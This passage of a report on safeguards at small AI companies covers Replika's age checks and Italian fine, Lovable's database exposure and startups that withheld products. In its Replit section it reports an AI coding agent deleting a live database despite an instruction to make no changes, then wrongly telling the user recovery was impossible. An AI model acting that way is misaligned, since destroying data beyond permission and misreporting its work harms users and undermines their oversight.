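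The two main app stores listed Replika as suitable for people over 17, but Luka's terms of service let younger teenagers use it with a parent's permission.

The Garante used its GDPR powers to stop Luka from processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect. Luka blocked the app in Italy. By the end of March, it had told the regulator that every sign-up page had an age gate, which asks for a date of birth and turns away anyone too young. Luka had also added a waiting period to stop children from immediately trying again with a different date, and had blocked sexual conversations for new users.

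Luka took less than two months to add protections that had been missing for more than five years. Cost can't explain the delay, because an engineer could build a basic age gate in a day or two. The small company behind Woebot, a mental-health chatbot that also launched in 2017, had already shown that it was feasible. It added an age check after the BBC found in December 2018 that the chatbot gave a badly inappropriate reply to a message about the sexual abuse of a 12-year-old.

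Luka told the regulator, the Garante, that it didn't offer Replika to minors, had chosen Apple's highest age rating and took data protection seriously. When the Garante formally notified it of the alleged violations, Luka gave no defence on the missing age checks. The Garante accepted that Luka didn't offer the service to children, so it dropped an allegation about how the company obtained children's consent. It upheld the rest of the case on age checks in its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

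By then Luka had had 26 months to improve the system, and the Garante's technical staff still found gaps:

- A child could sign up with a false date of birth, then enter the real one in the profile and keep using the app.
- Private browsing got around the 24-hour waiting period.
- The app asked users to confirm their age only if they stated outright that they were under 18.

These gaps suggest that a regulator can get a small company to add a safeguard quickly but may have trouble getting the company to make it work. Children can also easily get past an age gate by lying, so even a perfect one would have kept out only children who entered their real age.

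In May 2025 the Garante announced a €5 million fine against Luka, about as much as an ordinary startup raises in its seed round. The Garante had found missing safeguards and a risk to minors. It cited foreign press reports of self-harm but did not establish that Replika had injured a particular child. Luka appealed. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the Garante's fine against OpenAI, so Luka's might be annulled too, though the Cross-Border Data Forum noted that the court had not yet published its reasons in the OpenAI case.

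In February 2023 Luka cut off sexual conversations for existing users as well as new ones. The sudden change in a companion they had known for years distressed many adults, and Luka restored the feature for existing users the next month. As with Character.AI's teenagers, the safeguard was harder to introduce once people had become attached to the product.

### Replit and Lovable

Coding tools can do damage even when users have no emotional attachment to them. Replit, founded in 2016, sells an AI agent that builds software from a user's instructions. In July 2025 it had more than 30 million registered users. Despite its age, it still narrowly met this report's definition of early-stage because it had last raised money in an extension of its Series B round.

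Jason Lemkin, the investor behind SaaStr, had been building an app with Replit's agent for nine days when it deleted a live database of business contacts, although he had told it to make no changes. The Stack reproduces one of his posts about the incident, dated 18 July. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

By 23 July, according to Fortune (2025), Masad had announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its system for undoing changes, and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not alter anything. Separating test data from live data has been ordinary practice in software for decades, so the danger was well known and Replit could have addressed it before launching the agent.

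The harm was also limited because the data was recovered. Fortune reports that Lemkin restored it manually after the agent had wrongly told him this was impossible, but an interview quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post, credits Replit with the recovery. Tom's Hardware quotes a message from the agent saying it had "panicked instead of thinking". That message is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible confession without any access to what went wrong, and this agent had already been wrong about the recovery.

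Lovable, a Swedish competitor, was much closer to an ordinary startup in early 2025, with fewer than 50 employees and no Series A yet. That March a Replit employee, Matt Palmer, warned the company that some apps built with its software let strangers read their databases. Palmer and a colleague had scanned 1,645 of these apps and found the problem in 170, about one in ten.

In April, Lovable released a security scanner that checked whether an app had access rules but not whether the rules worked. Palmer published the flaw at the end of May. Lovable said its security had improved a great deal but wasn't yet as good as it wanted. It also treated app builders as partly responsible for protecting their data, although many had chosen Lovable because they couldn't program. Palmer worked for a competitor and had a motive to embarrass Lovable, but anyone could repeat the tests.

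### Small companies that held back

Some small companies have shown restraint before any known harm. In November 2025 Joe Braidwood shut down Yara AI, a therapy chatbot whose users numbered in the low thousands. He told Fortune he had come to think such chatbots were dangerous for people in crisis, and he cancelled a planned paid version. Outsiders can confirm that the service closed, but Braidwood's own account is the only evidence of his reason. The company was also short of money, so he may have given up less by closing it than it seems.

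OpenAI provides an older example that outsiders could check. In February 2019, it was three years old and had about 100 employees. That month it withheld the largest version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released progressively larger versions until November, while outside researchers studied how people might misuse them. Critics called the delay a publicity stunt. The delay was real, but OpenAI had no paying customers waiting for the model, and two graduate students trained a similar one that August.

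A refusal to sell is harder to verify. In June 2018 Brian Brackeen, then chief executive of the facial-recognition startup Kairos, publicly ruled out selling its software to police, partly because such systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned people. Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini independently tested Kairos's software that August and found that it misidentified the sex of 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Their test shows that the product had a serious fault, but not whether Kairos lost a contract by refusing to sell.

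Such refusals are probably much more common than the few famous examples suggest, since 37 startups reported them in the 2021 survey by Bessen and colleagues. But the companies answered anonymously, so nobody can check what they refused or whether another supplier took the work.

### What prompted the safeguards

The table compares the four companies whose products caused or allegedly caused harm. Staff and user figures are approximate, and "warning" means the earliest clearly dated warning that the company must have known about.

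| | Character.AI | Luka (Replika) | Replit | Lovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 130 in August 2024 | Dozens | Probably under 200 | Under 50 |
| Users | 20 million a month | 2 million | Over 30 million registered | About 500,000 |
| Dated warning | October 2024 | February 2023 | July 2025 | March 2025 |
| Time until a safeguard | A day for reminders and filters, 12 months for the ban | Under 2 months | Under a week | About a month for a partial scanner |
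| Who moved first | A bereaved parent, through a lawsuit | The press, then a regulator | A customer, in public posts | A competitor's employee |

No investor is publicly known to have been the first to press for safeguards in any of these cases. Lemkin invests in software companies, but he was Replit's customer. Investors may have pressed the companies in private. If Character.AI's investors did so before October 2024, they didn't get the company to keep children out of open-ended chats.

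The companies responded fastest when the person harmed was also the person paying. Lemkin could switch to a competitor and tell a large audience of software executives why, and the fixes made Replit's product more attractive to them. The market view predicts a quick response in such a case. A 14-year-old who uses a free chatbot has much less influence, and protecting him meant turning away users. Character.AI did that only under pressure from lawsuits and the threat of new laws, as the law view predicts.

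Lovable fits this pattern less well. Its customers had a strong interest in keeping their databases private, but many couldn't tell that anything was wrong. The databases could also hold information about the apps' users, so customers weren't the only people exposed. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of who was harmed from that of how much a fix cost.

A company's number of employees was a poor guide to how many people it could hurt. Lovable had fewer than 50 employees, but its flaw affected everyone who had entered private information into a vulnerable app. A rule that exempted companies with few employees would probably have missed Lovable, and so would a rule based on the capability of a company's own models, because Lovable rented its models.

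### Why harmful cases are overrepresented

The public hears mostly about users who were harmed, because people who avoid harm usually don't know it. Suppose 1,000 startups launch risky products, and half of them test carefully. If 1% of the careful companies and 5% of the careless ones cause a serious accident, the public will hear about five careful companies and 25 careless ones. Someone who counted only the accidents would conclude that 83% of startups are careless, when the true figure is 50%.

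Journalists and lawyers also choose which accidents to pursue. They can more easily build a story or a lawsuit around a company with millions of users, which makes small companies with large audiences look more common than they are. The many startups with a few hundred customers may do little harm, as supporters of the proportion view believe, and these cases can't show otherwise. But some harm never becomes public, because victims settle in private or don't connect it with the product.

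A fairer sample would include products whether or not they were known to have caused harm. Researchers could list every companion chatbot released in a given year and use archived sign-up pages and app-store records to see which ones asked for users' ages at launch. The sample would then include both Woebot and Replika, along with dozens of chatbots that nobody has sued or written about.
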